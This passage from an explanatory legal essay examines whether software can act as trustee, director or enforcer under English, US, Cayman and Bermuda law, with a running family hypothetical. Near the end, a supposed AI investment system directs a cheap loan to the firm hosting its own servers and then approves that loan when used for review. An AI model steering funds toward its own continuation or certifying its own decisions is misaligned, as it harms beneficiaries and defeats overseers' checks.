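Solum thought it probably was not a breach, for two reasons. First, the settlor can waive the rule against delegation in the trust's terms, as a Kansas court accepted in 1955. Second, the trustee is using an instrument rather than handing the work to another person, so a court might treat the program as part of the trust's terms. American courts had also begun to ask whether a delegation followed usual business practice, and under that test they would become more tolerant of programs as more trustees used them.

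Lloyd Brown, a lecturer at Swansea University, takes a much narrower view of English law in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees* (2024). He explains that the Trustee Act 2000 relaxed the old rule by letting trustees authorise "any person" to carry out their delegable functions as an agent. They must keep the arrangement under review, and if they take proper care they are not liable for the agent's mistakes.

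In *AI and trusteeship* (2025), Brown argues that such an agent has to be a legal person, because delegates are legally expected to bear responsibility. Software can therefore do only operational work, such as keeping records, calculating each beneficiary's share and searching for investments. It cannot give the investment advice that the Act requires trustees to obtain, since the adviser needs a licence under financial services law. The trustee also has to watch for conflicts of interest. If the program recommends a company in which Ben owns shares and does not flag the conflict, Ben is still accountable.

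Brown also argues that software lacks the necessary judgment. One of the cases concerns 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. A widow was entitled to 57.5% of those shares and five other people to the rest. When she died, the man who inherited from her asked the trustees to transfer her shares to him. But a majority stake brings control of the company, so it was worth more than 57.5% of the total, and the court had the shares sold on the open market to be fair to everyone. Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities. That is doubtful, because the extra value of a controlling stake is standard in company valuation and a good model would probably take it into account. The argument about legal persons is stronger, since it does not depend on how capable the software is.

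Brown and Solum disagree less than they seem to, because Brown mainly discusses trustees who choose to use AI, while Solum's stage two has a settlor who requires it. If Ana's will tells Ben to buy whatever shares are in a published index, Ben is carrying out the terms of the trust, not delegating to the people who compile the index. A clause telling him to buy whatever a program picks looks similar, as long as the program is a fixed rule that a court could inspect. It looks less similar if a software company updates the program every few months, because the company's judgment then affects what the trust buys, even though nobody appointed the company to any role.

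Even a very firm clause would not remove every duty. Trustees cannot use the trust document to escape the duty to keep accounts, and Brown describes loyalty as the irreducible core of the responsibility of a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, must act for another person's benefit. If following the program would enrich Ben at Felix's expense, the clause would be a weak defense.

### Delegating investments in the United States

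American law has a more generous starting point for investments. Most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law of 1994. As Palkowski (2026), in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, explains, it lets trustees delegate investment decisions if they take reasonable care over three tasks:

- selecting the agent
- setting the scope and terms of the delegation
- reviewing the agent's work from time to time

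The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski concludes that an AI system can probably be one. Ben would have to examine the system's track record and data, decide which assets it may trade, and check its results, including after updates. He would also have to be able to intervene, so this kind of delegation does not fit a binding instruction. If the model is too opaque for anyone to explain its choices, Ben may struggle to show that he selected it with care.

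Reading "agent" this way is a problem because the Act also puts a duty of reasonable care on the agent, and a program cannot owe a duty. A Pennsylvania court held in 2005 that a fiduciary who selects and reviews an agent properly is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. If a program counted as the agent, Ben could follow every step, escape liability and leave Felix with nobody to sue except perhaps the software's manufacturer. That would give a court good reason to treat the program as Ben's tool and its choices as his.

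Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, considers a more conventional arrangement, in which the trustee hires an investment firm that uses AI. The trustee has to find out how the firm uses AI, when hiring the firm and when reviewing its work. This arrangement fits the Act better, because the firm can owe a duty of care and Felix can sue it.

### An AI trustee with human protectors

Some scholars would go as far as stage three. In *Trust Law and AI*, Reyes (2024) argues that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, which is one that somebody set up deliberately. That includes discretionary trusts, in which the trustee decides who in a group receives money and how much. The attractions are lower costs and more consistent decisions. Reyes expects more difficulty with constructive trusts, which courts impose on people who hold property they should not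 keep, but thinks law reform could deal with it.

According to Brown, Reyes would have human protectors assist the AI trustee and would use contractual remedies for programming errors. Brown replies that AI has no legal personality and that neither measure relieves trustees of their accountability.

The point about personality is correct under current law, but it does not answer the argument for changing that law. The point about accountability is less clear, because with an AI trustee there may be no human trustee to hold accountable. Whether Felix can sue anyone depends largely on what the protectors do. If they review every large payment and are liable for letting a bad one through, he can sue them, but they are also doing much of a trustee's job and will want to be paid for it. If they only repair faults, Felix may have to rely on the software supplier's contract, which he never signed.

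Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, makes a similar proposal for company boards, with AI systems as independent directors who owe duties of care and loyalty. Li borrows the law professor Eugene Volokh's argument about AI judges, that society needs their judgment to be compassionate even if they feel no compassion themselves. By that test, an AI director should be assessed on whether it achieves what the law requires of a director. This is a good answer to the claim that only a being with a conscience can be a trustee. But Li's AI directors would sit beside human ones, partly because AI handles ethical dilemmas badly, and Li also worries about a "super director" that dominates the board's discussions. Brown expects the same problem when trustees rely too heavily on a program.

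A company also has shareholders who can remove a bad manager. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that an AI manager would first have to be capable of being a legal person, and that the owners would then control it through contracts, monitoring and a power to remove it. An ownerless entity would have to give those powers to a protector or enforcer, who has less reason to use them.

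### A trustee trained on the settlor

Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, proposed in a May 2025 magazine article training a model on the settlor so that it decides as she would have. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, lists the possible training material: emails, texts, social media posts, journals and the settlor's answers to hypothetical questions.

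The proposal addresses the difficulty of knowing what a dead settlor would have wanted. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in one Californian county. It grew enormously after her death, and the trustees considered helping people in other counties too. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer wanted his family to preserve his paper, *The World*, for reasons beyond profit, but it began to lose money after he died. In both cases trustees and judges had to work out the settlor's wishes themselves. Murphy suggests that they could instead ask a model trained on the settlor.

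A model trained on Buck's letters might not show what she would have wanted. The letters would have come from a time when the fortune was much smaller, so the model's output would be a guess at how she would have felt about a sum she never had. Human trustees guess too, but not in her style, and Felix may find it hard to argue with something that sounds like his sister.

Murphy accepts that software cannot legally be a trustee, and suggests this way round the problem:

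1. Ana's trust names an LLC as trustee, and the LLC owns the shares and bonds.
2. A human manager, here Ben, runs the LLC.
3. The LLC's operating agreement requires Ben to follow the model's directions.

In milder versions, the model only advises a human trustee or shares decisions with human co-trustees. A settlor can offer trustees guidance in a document called a letter of wishes, and Murphy compares the model to a living version of that letter.

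The LLC version has practical problems. An ordinary LLC may not qualify as a trustee, because most states allow only individuals and certain kinds of entity, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. The LLC also needs a member, unless Ana wants to rely on the disputed law of memberless companies. A member could probably amend the operating agreement to free Ben from the model.

Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the model's errors and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Ben cannot be much of a safeguard if he must follow the model's instructions, so the operating agreement would need to specify when he may refuse.

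### When Ben should refuse

One year the model directs Ben to pay all the income to the map archive, because Ana's emails mention the archive so often. The trust gives the income to Felix. Ben should refuse, whatever the operating agreement says. The LLC is the trustee and owes Felix that money, and an agreement about its internal affairs cannot reduce what the LLC owes a beneficiary who never consented. If Ben obeys, the LLC is liable to Felix, and Ben may be liable for his part in the breach.

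A harder case arises if Ben gets an instruction from the model to sell everything and buy shares in one shipping company, whose founder Ana admired. The trust doesn't forbid shipping shares, but the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires a trustee to diversify unless, because of special circumstances, the trust is better off undiversified. Admiration for a founder is unlikely to count. Unless the trust document relaxes the duty to diversify, the LLC breaches that duty by following the instruction. So Ana would need to put the instruction to follow the model in the trust as well as in the operating agreement.

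She might then hope Ben could rely on the law of directed trusts. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee, usually called a trust director, holds a power such as choosing the investments. Delaware passed the first statute on these trusts in 1986, and nearly every state now has one, according to Ferges, Dibble and colleagues in *Who's the Boss?* (2023). Directed trusts are useful when a family wants a bank as trustee but the bank does not want responsibility for the family business.

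The model law is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017). Morley and Sitkoff, who helped lead the drafting, explain in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018) that it attaches a trustee's duties to whoever holds a trustee's powers, so the director owes the duties a trustee would owe in the same position. The trustee has to take reasonable steps to carry out the director's decisions and is not liable for doing so, but must refuse if complying would be "willful misconduct". A trustee who is unsure can ask a court. Unless the trust says otherwise, the trustee has no duty to monitor the director or to warn the beneficiaries about a decision that looks unwise.

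Under these rules, if a director with power over investments ordered the shipping purchase, Ben's LLC would probably have to comply, even if Ben thought the purchase foolish. Knowingly giving Felix's income to the archive would be much harder to defend.

But the model cannot be the director, because the Act defines a trust director as a "person", meaning an individual, a business or some other legal entity. Murphy suggests that the model could serve as trust director or protector, but under this Act a human or a company would have to hold the office and consult the model. That would help Felix, because the director would owe him a trustee's duties even when the model made the choice.

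If Ana names no director and tells the trustee to obey the model, the LLC may not get a directed trustee's protection, since no director has directed it. Ben's best argument would be Solum's, that the program is part of the trust's terms. The Act defines those terms by the settlor's intent, as expressed in the trust document or shown by other admissible evidence. Ana certainly intended the trustee to follow the model, but it is less clear that she intended the shipping purchase, since the model only predicted that she would have approved of it.

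A model that keeps deciding for the settlor after her death also revives an old objection to letting the dead control property. The rule against perpetuities limits how long such control can last, but many places have weakened or abolished it. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that lawmakers should reconsider these reforms because they did not anticipate software that keeps a dead person's intentions active. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* argues that in families, one generation has always had to stop deciding so that the next could learn how. On tax, Murphy warns that if the settlor keeps too much control through the model, the trust may count as part of her taxable estate.

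### When nobody is accountable

Some states protect beneficiaries less than the uniform act does. Delaware lets a trust provide that its director is not a fiduciary, and in many states a trustee is not liable for following a director's instructions. Ferges and colleagues ask whether a settlor could combine such rules so that neither the trustee nor the director is accountable, and whether the result would still be a trust.

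The few court decisions on directors' powers do not settle this. A Florida appeal court let a trust protector amend a disputed trust, which in effect ended a lawsuit over the trust's meaning. In an Arizona case, an arbitrator upheld a settlor's $200,000 gift to her hairdresser. The protector then amended the trust to remove the gift, but the appeal court disallowed the change.

The lawyer Matthew Erskine thinks AI will make the problem worse. His paper *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (2026) describes a trust that several states would already allow. It removes the duty of good faith and excuses the trustee from most liability. Its investment director is not a fiduciary, and nobody tells the beneficiaries that the trust exists. The director lets an AI platform move the money without a human reviewing each decision, and the platform causes a large loss. The director owes the beneficiaries nothing, the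 trustee was following instructions, and the software is not a legal person.

Most of this gap comes from the trust document and the state's law. The beneficiaries would be no better off if the director had relied on a careless human friend. AI does add to the risk, because people tend to accept automated output even when it is wrong, and they have less reason to check it if they face no penalty. The platform's reasoning may also be too opaque for anyone to work out later what went wrong. Still, Erskine's scenario arises only if the settlor chooses every one of these terms. Under the uniform act, the director would have owed a trustee's duties and the beneficiaries could have sued.

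The scenario also brings back Sir William Grant's view that uncontrolled power over property amounts to ownership. A judge who accepted this view might hold that the director owned the property outright, or that the arrangement had failed and the property should return to the settlor's estate.

### What an ordinary trust allows today

In England and the United States, Ben may lawfully use software for advice, but he remains responsible for what he decides. Software cannot lawfully be a trustee in either country. If Ana named a program as her only trustee, the trust would probably survive, because courts normally appoint a replacement when the named trustee cannot act.

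Binding instructions fall in between. A clause in the trust document requiring the trustee to follow a program's output on routine investments would probably work, though it would be more secure in American states with directed-trust statutes than in England. The trustee would not have to follow output that would cause a clear breach of trust. A clause letting a program choose how much Felix and Greta each receive would be much riskier, because American trustees are not supposed to delegate such decisions and Brown would reserve them for human trustees in England.

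No court has yet decided whether the output of a model that its supplier keeps updating can be a term of a trust, whether a trustee who obeys a model gets the protection of a directed trustee, or how far an operating agreement can bind the manager of a trustee company. Until courts settle these questions, Ana would do better to appoint a human or a company as trust director, let the director consult the model, and write down that Ben may refuse.

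## The Cayman STAR trust: a purpose, a trustee and an enforcer

Felix and Greta could take a bad trustee to court, but a trust for a purpose has nobody in their position. The Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, addressed this problem in 1997 with the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law. Lawyers call trusts under this law STAR trusts. According to the Cayman Islands General Registry's *Types of Trusts*, the islands passed the law in response to popular demand for non-charitable purpose trusts.

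The settlor of a STAR trust appoints an enforcer, a person with legal standing to hold the trustee to the terms of the trust. A STAR trust can also have beneficiaries, but only an enforcer has the right to sue that beneficiaries would have in an ordinary trust.

### Purposes of almost any kind

The rules are now in Part VIII of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020). The settlor has to put the trust in writing and declare that Part VIII applies to it. The trust may serve people, purposes or both, and any purpose is allowed if it is lawful and not contrary to public policy. Ana could use one trust to maintain the map archive and pay Greta's school fees.

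A STAR trust can last for ever. Ordinary Cayman trusts gained the same option only in 2024, as Collas Crill's *Guide To Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2025) explains. The beneficiaries of a STAR trust cannot agree to end it and share out the property, as those of an ordinary trust sometimes can. Even a STAR trust with beneficiaries therefore has nobody who can behave like an owner.

Vague purposes, which helped to defeat the Astor trust in England, rarely invalidate a STAR trust in Cayman. The deed can let the trustee or someone else decide what an unclear purpose means, and Mourant's *Cayman Islands*, a guide by another law firm, reports that most deeds do. If that fails, the court can rewrite the trust or set a plan for running it. The court may declare the trust void only if the purposes are uncertain and the evidence does not show what the settlor generally intended.

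The trustee must ask the court to reform a STAR trust if carrying it out becomes impossible, impracticable, unlawful or contrary to public policy, or if the trust no longer achieves what the settlor generally intended. This doesn't apply if the deed provides its own way to reform the trust. The court keeps as close as it can to the original intention. If no reform would be consistent with that intention, the trustee must deal with the property as if the trust had failed.

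A STAR trust may not hold land in the Cayman Islands, but it may own shares in a company that does.

Theft normally involves taking property that belongs to someone else, so the offence is hard to apply when property has no owner. The Cayman Islands statute therefore treats the property of a STAR trust as belonging to others under criminal law, so a trustee or enforcer who sets out to defeat the trust can be guilty of stealing from it.

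### Who may be trustee and who may be enforcer

The trustee of a STAR trust must be, or include, a trust corporation. This is a company that either holds a Cayman trust licence or is registered under the same licensing law as a controlled subsidiary or a private trust company, which typically acts for one family's trusts. The court can waive the rule if satisfied that the trust will not be harmed. Anyone who knowingly runs a STAR trust without a trust corporation can be imprisoned for up to five years, unless they are only protecting the property or correcting the breach.

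The trustee must keep records at the trust corporation's office in Cayman, including the terms of the trust, the names of the trustee and enforcers, and every payment. Cayman trustees must also record who exercises "ultimate effective control" of a trust.

The rules for enforcers are much looser. An enforcer can be an individual or a company, and Part VIII does not require it to be licensed, resident in Cayman or independent of the settlor. The deed can give the enforcer a right or a duty to enforce the trust. At least one enforcer must have full legal capacity and be either a beneficiary or someone who has a duty to enforce the trust and is fit and willing to do so. A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so at least one enforcer must have that duty.

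An enforcer has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly so that the trustee carries out the trust properly, unless the deed shows a different intention. An enforcer can inspect the trust's documents, demand information and apply to the court. If the trustee misuses the property, the enforcer can sue on behalf of the trust to recover it, even from third parties. The trustee, another enforcer or anyone the deed expressly authorises can sue an enforcer who neglects the duty.

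If Ben is the only enforcer of Ana's trust and he dies, the trustee has 30 days to ask the court to appoint a new enforcer, supervise the trust itself or make some other order. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence and faces a fine of 10,000 dollars. A trustee who accepts property without taking steps to ensure that the settlor understands who will be able to enforce the trust can go to prison for five years.

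The weakness of the 30-day rule is that it relies on the trustee to report its own lack of supervision. Only a trustee or an enforcer can ask the court to appoint a new enforcer under these provisions. If Ben was the only enforcer and the trustee doesn't report the vacancy, perhaps nobody else knows that the trust exists.

### An enforcer who gave the orders

In January 2024 the enforcer of a STAR trust, which the court called the A Trust, asked the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands to approve an instruction he had decided to give the trustee. The trust had no beneficiaries. It held shares in a company, and its purpose depended on how the trustee used the rights attached to them. The deed required the trustee to use those rights as the enforcer instructed in writing. He sought the court's approval before giving the instruction because he thought the decision momentous.

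Trustees often seek this kind of approval, which lawyers call a blessing, but no published judgment dealt with an enforcer who wanted one. Mr Justice Kawaley held that an enforcer could apply, because the statute gives enforcers a trustee's right to ask the court for advice or directions. Carey Olsen's *Written the STARs*, by the Cayman firm that acted for the enforcer, sets out the four questions the judge then considered:

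1. Did the enforcer have the power to give this instruction?
2. Had he genuinely concluded that it would further the trust's purposes?
3. Could a reasonable enforcer have reached the same conclusion?
4. Did he have a conflict of interest that should prevent the court from approving it?

The judge approved the instruction. The deed clearly gave the enforcer the power, and he had thought carefully, taken legal advice and told the court about anything that might look like a conflict of interest. The Cayman lawyer Aleisha Brown explains in *STAR Trusts* that a decision-maker whose decision the court has approved is treated as having done his duty on that matter, but loses this protection if he did not fully disclose the facts.

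The clause in the A Trust was a binding instruction, and the judge did not object to it. That helps a settlor who wants a trustee to follow a program. But the trustee was obeying Ben, who had a fiduciary duty and had to satisfy the court that he had reached a genuine conclusion. If he simply forwarded a program's output, he would have no conclusion of his own to present.

The case also shows that an enforcer can do much more than monitor the trustee. The A Trust's deed obliged the trustee to obey the enforcer, but the trustee would also have been the obvious party to take him to court if he had given a foolish instruction.

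### Who may speak for the trust

The G Trust was a STAR trust with beneficiaries as well as an enforcer. Its trustee wanted the court to interpret a document called a Deed of Addition and, if necessary, correct it. In December 2023 Kawaley let the trustee go ahead with the case. He provisionally suggested that certain beneficiaries should put the opposing arguments, with the trust paying their costs.

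He changed his mind in February 2024. According to Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024), he accepted that a request to correct a document does not automatically need an opponent. He also found no proper basis for assuming that beneficiaries should oppose it just because they were beneficiaries, since the statute makes enforcement the enforcer's job. He left the judge hearing the main case to decide who should argue what.

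Beneficiaries may therefore still get a hearing, but they cannot count on one. According to Collas Crill, the court confirmed in later rulings on the G Trust that an enforcer may ask it to order beneficiaries to pay costs if their conduct has caused the trust significant expense. A beneficiary who suspects that the trustee is wasting money would be wise to persuade the enforcer first.

### The Formosa Plastics trusts

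Purpose trusts can control very large businesses. The brothers Yung-Ching and Yung-Tsai Wang founded Formosa Plastics Group in the 1950s and built it into one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates. Between 2001 and 2013, five purpose trusts in Bermuda received assets from their fortune. The assets in dispute were worth at least US$14 billion, according to the Supreme Court of Bermuda's 2022 judgment in *Wong Wen Young v Grand View PTC Limited et al*. Bermuda's law on purpose trusts differs from Cayman's in some respects.

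The first of the five was the Wang Family Trust. Despite its name, it gives the family nothing. It held investment companies that owned Formosa shares worth about US$567 million in 2001 and more than US$3.5 billion by the time of a later appeal. According to the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), its purposes include keeping the group prosperous and competitive, supporting the founders' charities and "improving the standard of living for mankind".

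Each trust had its own private trust company as trustee. The founders had 17 children between them, and in the early years four of those children sat on the trustee's board with Wen-Hsiung Hung, a long-serving employee. The law firm acting for Winston Wong, Yung-Ching's eldest son, reported in Baker McKenzie's *Europe* (2022) that the relatives who ran the trustee companies were also the enforcers and protectors, "in a somewhat circular arrangement", and that no professional administrator was involved. The firm was on the other side of the case, so its wording is not neutral, but it is still a problem for the same people to hold each other to account.

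The founders had no formal power over the first four trusts, but they acted as if they did, and the managers let them. Winston Wong argued that this showed the brothers had misunderstood what they were signing. Kawaley, who also heard this case, disagreed. He found that the managers deferred to the founders because the two men were revered in the company and the family, and that the founders' control in practice did not show they had misunderstood the law.

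He upheld the trusts in June 2022, finding that Bermuda law allowed a single trust to have both charitable and non-charitable purposes and that the purposes were certain enough to carry out. However, he set aside the transfer of Yung-Ching's half of the assets into the last trust, set up in 2013 after Yung-Ching's death, because nobody had obtained authority from his estate. The appeal court heard the case in January 2025. Appleby's *Purpose trusts* (2026) reported in April 2026 that judgment was still pending.

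A separate dispute concerned the Global Resource Trust, an ordinary trust for the founders' descendants. Its trustee had the same directors and could add or exclude any person as a beneficiary. In 2005 the trustee added the purpose trust, the Wang Family Trust, as a beneficiary, excluded every family member and gave the purpose trust the whole fund. The fund was later worth about US$560 million.

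The wording of the power was broad enough to allow this. The Bermuda appeal court accepted what the trustee had done, but the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and Cayman, unanimously overturned that decision in December 2022. It held that a trustee may use a power only for the purpose for which the settlor gave it, and that the power in this family trust was not given to remove the family. The Privy Council also observed that the trustee had never asked a court to approve this momentous decision.

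All the challengers were relatives who wanted property back, and none was trying to make the trustees carry out the purposes better. In the Global Resource case, the relatives could sue because they had been beneficiaries of an ordinary trust. If it had been a STAR trust, they would probably have had to rely on an enforcer, who might have been one of the directors who had excluded them.

Bermuda lets more people enforce a purpose trust than Cayman does. It abolished the requirement for an enforcer in 2009. According to Appleby, the settlor, a trustee or anyone the court considers to have a sufficient interest can now ask the court to enforce the trust, and the Attorney General can do so as a last resort. In Cayman, Ana has more control over who can sue, but if she chooses badly, there may be nobody else who can enforce the trust.

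### A trust to keep an AI system running

Suppose Ana puts US$10 million into a STAR trust whose purposes are to keep an AI investment system running and to invest the money as the system decides. The trustee is a licensed Cayman trust company, Ben is the only enforcer, and the trust has no beneficiaries.

Unlike a Swiss foundation, a STAR trust does not need anyone to benefit from it. Its purposes must not offend public policy, but keeping a program running seems unlikely to do so and would probably be a valid purpose.

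Ana should define the system carefully, because its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. If the next model chooses investments quite differently, the trustee needs to know whether it is still the system Ana meant, and she can give the trustee the power to decide. If the supplier shuts the system down, the court can look for a substitute, provided Ana's general intention was broad enough to include one. If she cared only about this particular system, the trust would probably fail.

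The system cannot be the sole trustee, because at least one trustee must be a licensed or registered company. It cannot be a co-trustee either, because it is not a legal person, and it would still not be one if a court waived the requirement for a trust corporation.

The system could bind the trustee to a considerable extent. Mourant advises that any obligation two parties could agree by contract can become a trust obligation under the STAR regime. A deed can also remove the trustee's duty to diversify, which settlors commonly do to keep a family business in a trust. Because Ana made following the system a purpose of the trust, the trustee could answer a complaint about delegation more easily than one who had chosen to rely on software.

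In the A Trust case, Kawaley treated the STAR regime as a modification of ordinary trust law, not a separate system. An instruction to do something dishonest or unlawful, or to use a power for the wrong purpose, would therefore not protect the trustee. If the system's output were an instruction to give the whole US$10 million to a different trust, the trustee would still have to ask what Ana's powers were for, however broadly she had worded them.

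Using the system only for advice is simpler. The trust company could check its recommendations against the deed and then invest, as it might with any other research. But if following the system is one of the trust's purposes, the company would need a good reason to reject a recommendation. Ana's deed should therefore list some acceptable reasons, such as fraud, a technical fault or a conflict of interest.

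The system could not serve as the trust's enforcer. Part VIII does not require an enforcer to hold a licence, but an enforcer is a person with standing to bring a lawsuit, and software has none. If Ana named only the system, the trust would have no qualified enforcer from the first day. It would probably survive, because the trustee would have 30 days to apply to the court, which could appoint someone who qualified.

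The deed could oblige Ben to investigate, or even to sue, whenever the system reports that a payment breaks the rules. A clause that stopped him from suing unless the system agreed would be much riskier, because it might leave him without a real duty to enforce the trust. A pure purpose trust must have an enforcer with that duty.

The system could be very useful to Ben as an adviser. It could read every invoice and compare every trade with the deed, which few human enforcers would have the patience to do. Ben would then decide what to do about the results.

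A company could also be enforcer, so Ana might appoint one whose internal rules require it to follow the system. As with a company on a Panamanian foundation council, whether a human must be involved in running it depends on the law governing that company.

A STAR trust does not need a protector, but Ana could appoint one to veto investments or replace the trustee. As in Liechtenstein, software cannot hold this office, but the deed could give the software's output the effect of a veto.

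In March 2026 the Privy Council considered a protector's veto in a Bermuda case. According to the court's summary, quoted in The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, the holder of a veto is by default free to use it as he likes, "save perhaps a requirement of good faith". Any further limit has to come from the document that grants the veto. A human protector who acts in bad faith can at least be held to account. If the veto depends on a program, Ana has to write every safeguard into the deed.

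The trust company must also record who has ultimate effective control of the trust. It cannot name the system, because the system is not a person. If the supplier's engineers can change the investment decisions with an update, the supplier may be the correct entry, even though Ana never gave it a formal role.

### When the trustee and the enforcer use the same system

Northgate, the storage firm, now also runs the servers that host the investment system. The system directs the trust company to lend Northgate US$4 million at a low interest rate. The loan makes some sense because the system cannot run if Northgate goes out of business. An employee at the trust company sees that the instruction is genuine and makes the loan.

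Ben receives the quarterly accounts and uses the same system to check them. It finds that the loan complied with the deed, because the deed requires the trustee to follow the system. Ben files the report. Six months later Northgate goes bankrupt, and most of the money is gone.

The enforcer was independent of the trustee on paper, but one program made the loan and reviewed it. A fault in that program, or a supplier with a stake in the outcome, could produce both the bad loan and the favourable review. Ben might have caught the problem by asking a banker whether anyone else would have lent to Northgate on those terms.

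Ben probably breached his duty by letting the system decide whether the trustee had behaved properly. The trust company may have breached its duty too, unless the deed excused it from looking at the terms of a loan. But somebody has to bring the case, and the trust has no beneficiaries to do so. The Attorney General's usual role is to protect charities. The trustee and the enforcer can sue each other, but both relied on the system that approved the loan.

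The 30-day rule does not help much either. It applies if there is no fit and willing enforcer, and one could argue that Ben is no longer fit. But the trustee commits an offence only if it knowingly fails to go to court, and a trustee that saw nothing wrong with the loan is unlikely to think Ben unfit. The law on theft does not apply to them, because neither of them meant to defeat the trust.

The Formosa litigation suggests that a court would not declare the trust void just because its office-holders had deferred to somebody else. In that case, the deference came to light because rich and determined relatives had a claim to the assets. Ana's relatives might also try to set her trust aside, but if they won, the money would not go towards running the system.

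The trustee and Ben never asked for the court's blessing, so they would have had no court protection even if the loan had gone well. If Ben had applied, he would have had to explain why he thought the loan served the trust's purposes and disclose that the system's output favoured its own host. He might have noticed the problem while preparing the application.

Ana can reduce the risk when she writes the deed. She could appoint Clara as a second enforcer, with a duty to enforce, and forbid her to rely on the investment system or its supplier. Clara could search the accounts with a different program, but two programs built on similar data may miss the same problems. The deed should therefore also require her to question the trust company's staff herself each year. It could also require her written consent for loans to the supplier or the host.

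The statute lets Ana authorise someone else to sue a careless enforcer, and she could choose an institution likely to outlive Ben and Clara, such as a university. She could also give Clara the power to replace the trustee, because a new trustee can sue the old one for its breaches. Clara will want a fee, which the deed should fix so that the investment system cannot reduce it.

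## The orphan company in securitization

Besides keeping an AI system running, a STAR trust can hold the shares of a company whose only business is to own a pool of loans. Bankers call a company that serves a single deal a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV. It is an orphan SPV if a trustee holds its shares for charity or for a purpose, so that nobody in the deal owns it.

Banks use special purpose vehicles (SPVs) for securitization, which means turning loans into bonds that investors can buy. By 2004, American securitization vehicles owed investors almost $1.8 trillion, excluding mortgage deals, as Gorton and Souleles report in *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* (2007). Such a vehicle can run for years under ordinary contracts, with almost nobody making decisions and no AI.

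### Building an orphan

Suppose Harbour Bank has lent $100 million to people buying cars. The borrowers will repay over several years, but Harbour wants cash now to make new loans.

1. A corporate services firm sets up a company, Pier Ltd, with a handful of shares worth a few dollars. A share trustee holds them on trust for charity.
2. The services firm supplies Pier's directors, office address and bookkeeping. Ben now works for this firm and is one of the directors.
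3. Pier sells $80 million of senior notes and $15 million of junior notes to investors. Notes are a kind of bond. Harbour lends Pier another $5 million.
4. Pier pays the whole $100 million to Harbour and receives the car loans.
5. Harbour goes on collecting the borrowers' payments, but now as Pier's servicer and for a fee.
6. A note trustee, usually a bank or trust company, holds a claim over the car loans on the investors' behalf and acts for them if something goes wrong.

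Harbour must really sell the loans. If it promises to cover Pier's losses, a court may decide that Harbour only borrowed money and used the loans as security. Harbour's other creditors could then reach the loans if it failed. Gorton and Souleles note that some American courts treat such a promise as nearly conclusive evidence of borrowing, while others weigh it among several factors.

### Why the lenders want no owner

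Investors who buy Pier's notes accept two unusual clauses. Under a limited recourse clause, they can claim only what the car loans produce, so if the money runs out before Pier has paid everybody, they cannot pursue Pier for the rest. Under a non-petition clause, they promise not to ask a court to put Pier into bankruptcy. Without that promise, one unhappy investor could start proceedings that delay everyone else's payments.

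Neither clause stops Pier itself from filing for bankruptcy. American law does not let a company give up that right in advance, so lawyers make filing difficult instead. Pier's founding documents forbid it to take on other debts, merge or start another business. They also require an independent director's consent before it files.

An owner could undo much of this. If Harbour held Pier's shares, it could appoint directors who would put Pier into bankruptcy when that suited Harbour. If Harbour failed, its creditors might ask a court to combine the two companies' assets. *Asset backed securities costs and benefits bankruptcy remoteness* argues that keeping loans out of the bank's bankruptcy protects investors from dilution, in which other claims reduce what they receive. Ordinary secured lending does not give them the same protection. A trustee holding shares for charity has no business of its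 own to rescue and little to gain from interfering.

Harbour doesn't need the shares because it keeps most of what makes them valuable. Corrigan (2023), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Banks*, argues that many securitization vehicles have an innovative design that gives banks the residual exposure, or whatever is left after everyone else's claims are paid. Harbour gets this exposure through its $5 million loan, which ranks behind both classes of notes.

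### One year of payments

In its first year Pier receives $6.0 million in interest from car buyers. For simplicity, this example assumes that nobody repays principal that year. Pier has to pay people in a fixed order, which lawyers call a waterfall.

| Payment | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | | $6,000,000 |
| Fees to the servicer, trustees and services firm | $200,000 | $5,800,000 |
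| Senior notes: 4% of $80 million | $3,200,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Junior notes: 7% of $15 million | $1,050,000 | $1,550,000 |
| Profit that Pier keeps | $1,000 | $1,549,000 |
| Harbour, on its $5 million loan | $1,549,000 | $0 |

Harbour earns about 31% on its $5 million. The charity can hope for $1,000 at most.

If many borrowers lose their jobs the next year and Pier receives only $4.0 million, $3.4 million goes to fees and the senior noteholders. The junior noteholders get the remaining $600,000, which is $450,000 less than Pier owes them, and nothing is left for Pier or Harbour. Losses of principal fall in the opposite order. If $8 million of the car loans turn out to be worthless, Harbour loses its $5 million, the junior noteholders lose $3 million, and the senior noteholders lose nothing.

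The contract fixed these amounts before the first borrower made a payment, so nobody at Pier chose them, and a spreadsheet can calculate them.

### "Robot firms"

Gorton and Souleles describe SPVs as "essentially robot firms" that have no employees or premises, make no substantive economic decisions and cannot go bankrupt. They also use the word "automaton" for the SPVs that qualified for special treatment under American accounting rules. An SPV resembles a robot because its contracts give it rules to follow and leave it no important decisions to make. Gorton and Souleles did not have software in mind.

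The contracts can deal with some kinds of trouble. Gorton and Souleles give the example of a pool of credit card debts that earns 18% a year. Investors take 7%, collecting the money costs 2%, and unpaid debts cost 5%, which leaves 4%. If the remainder falls to zero or below for three months in a row, the SPV starts repaying its investors early, without anyone needing to hold a meeting.

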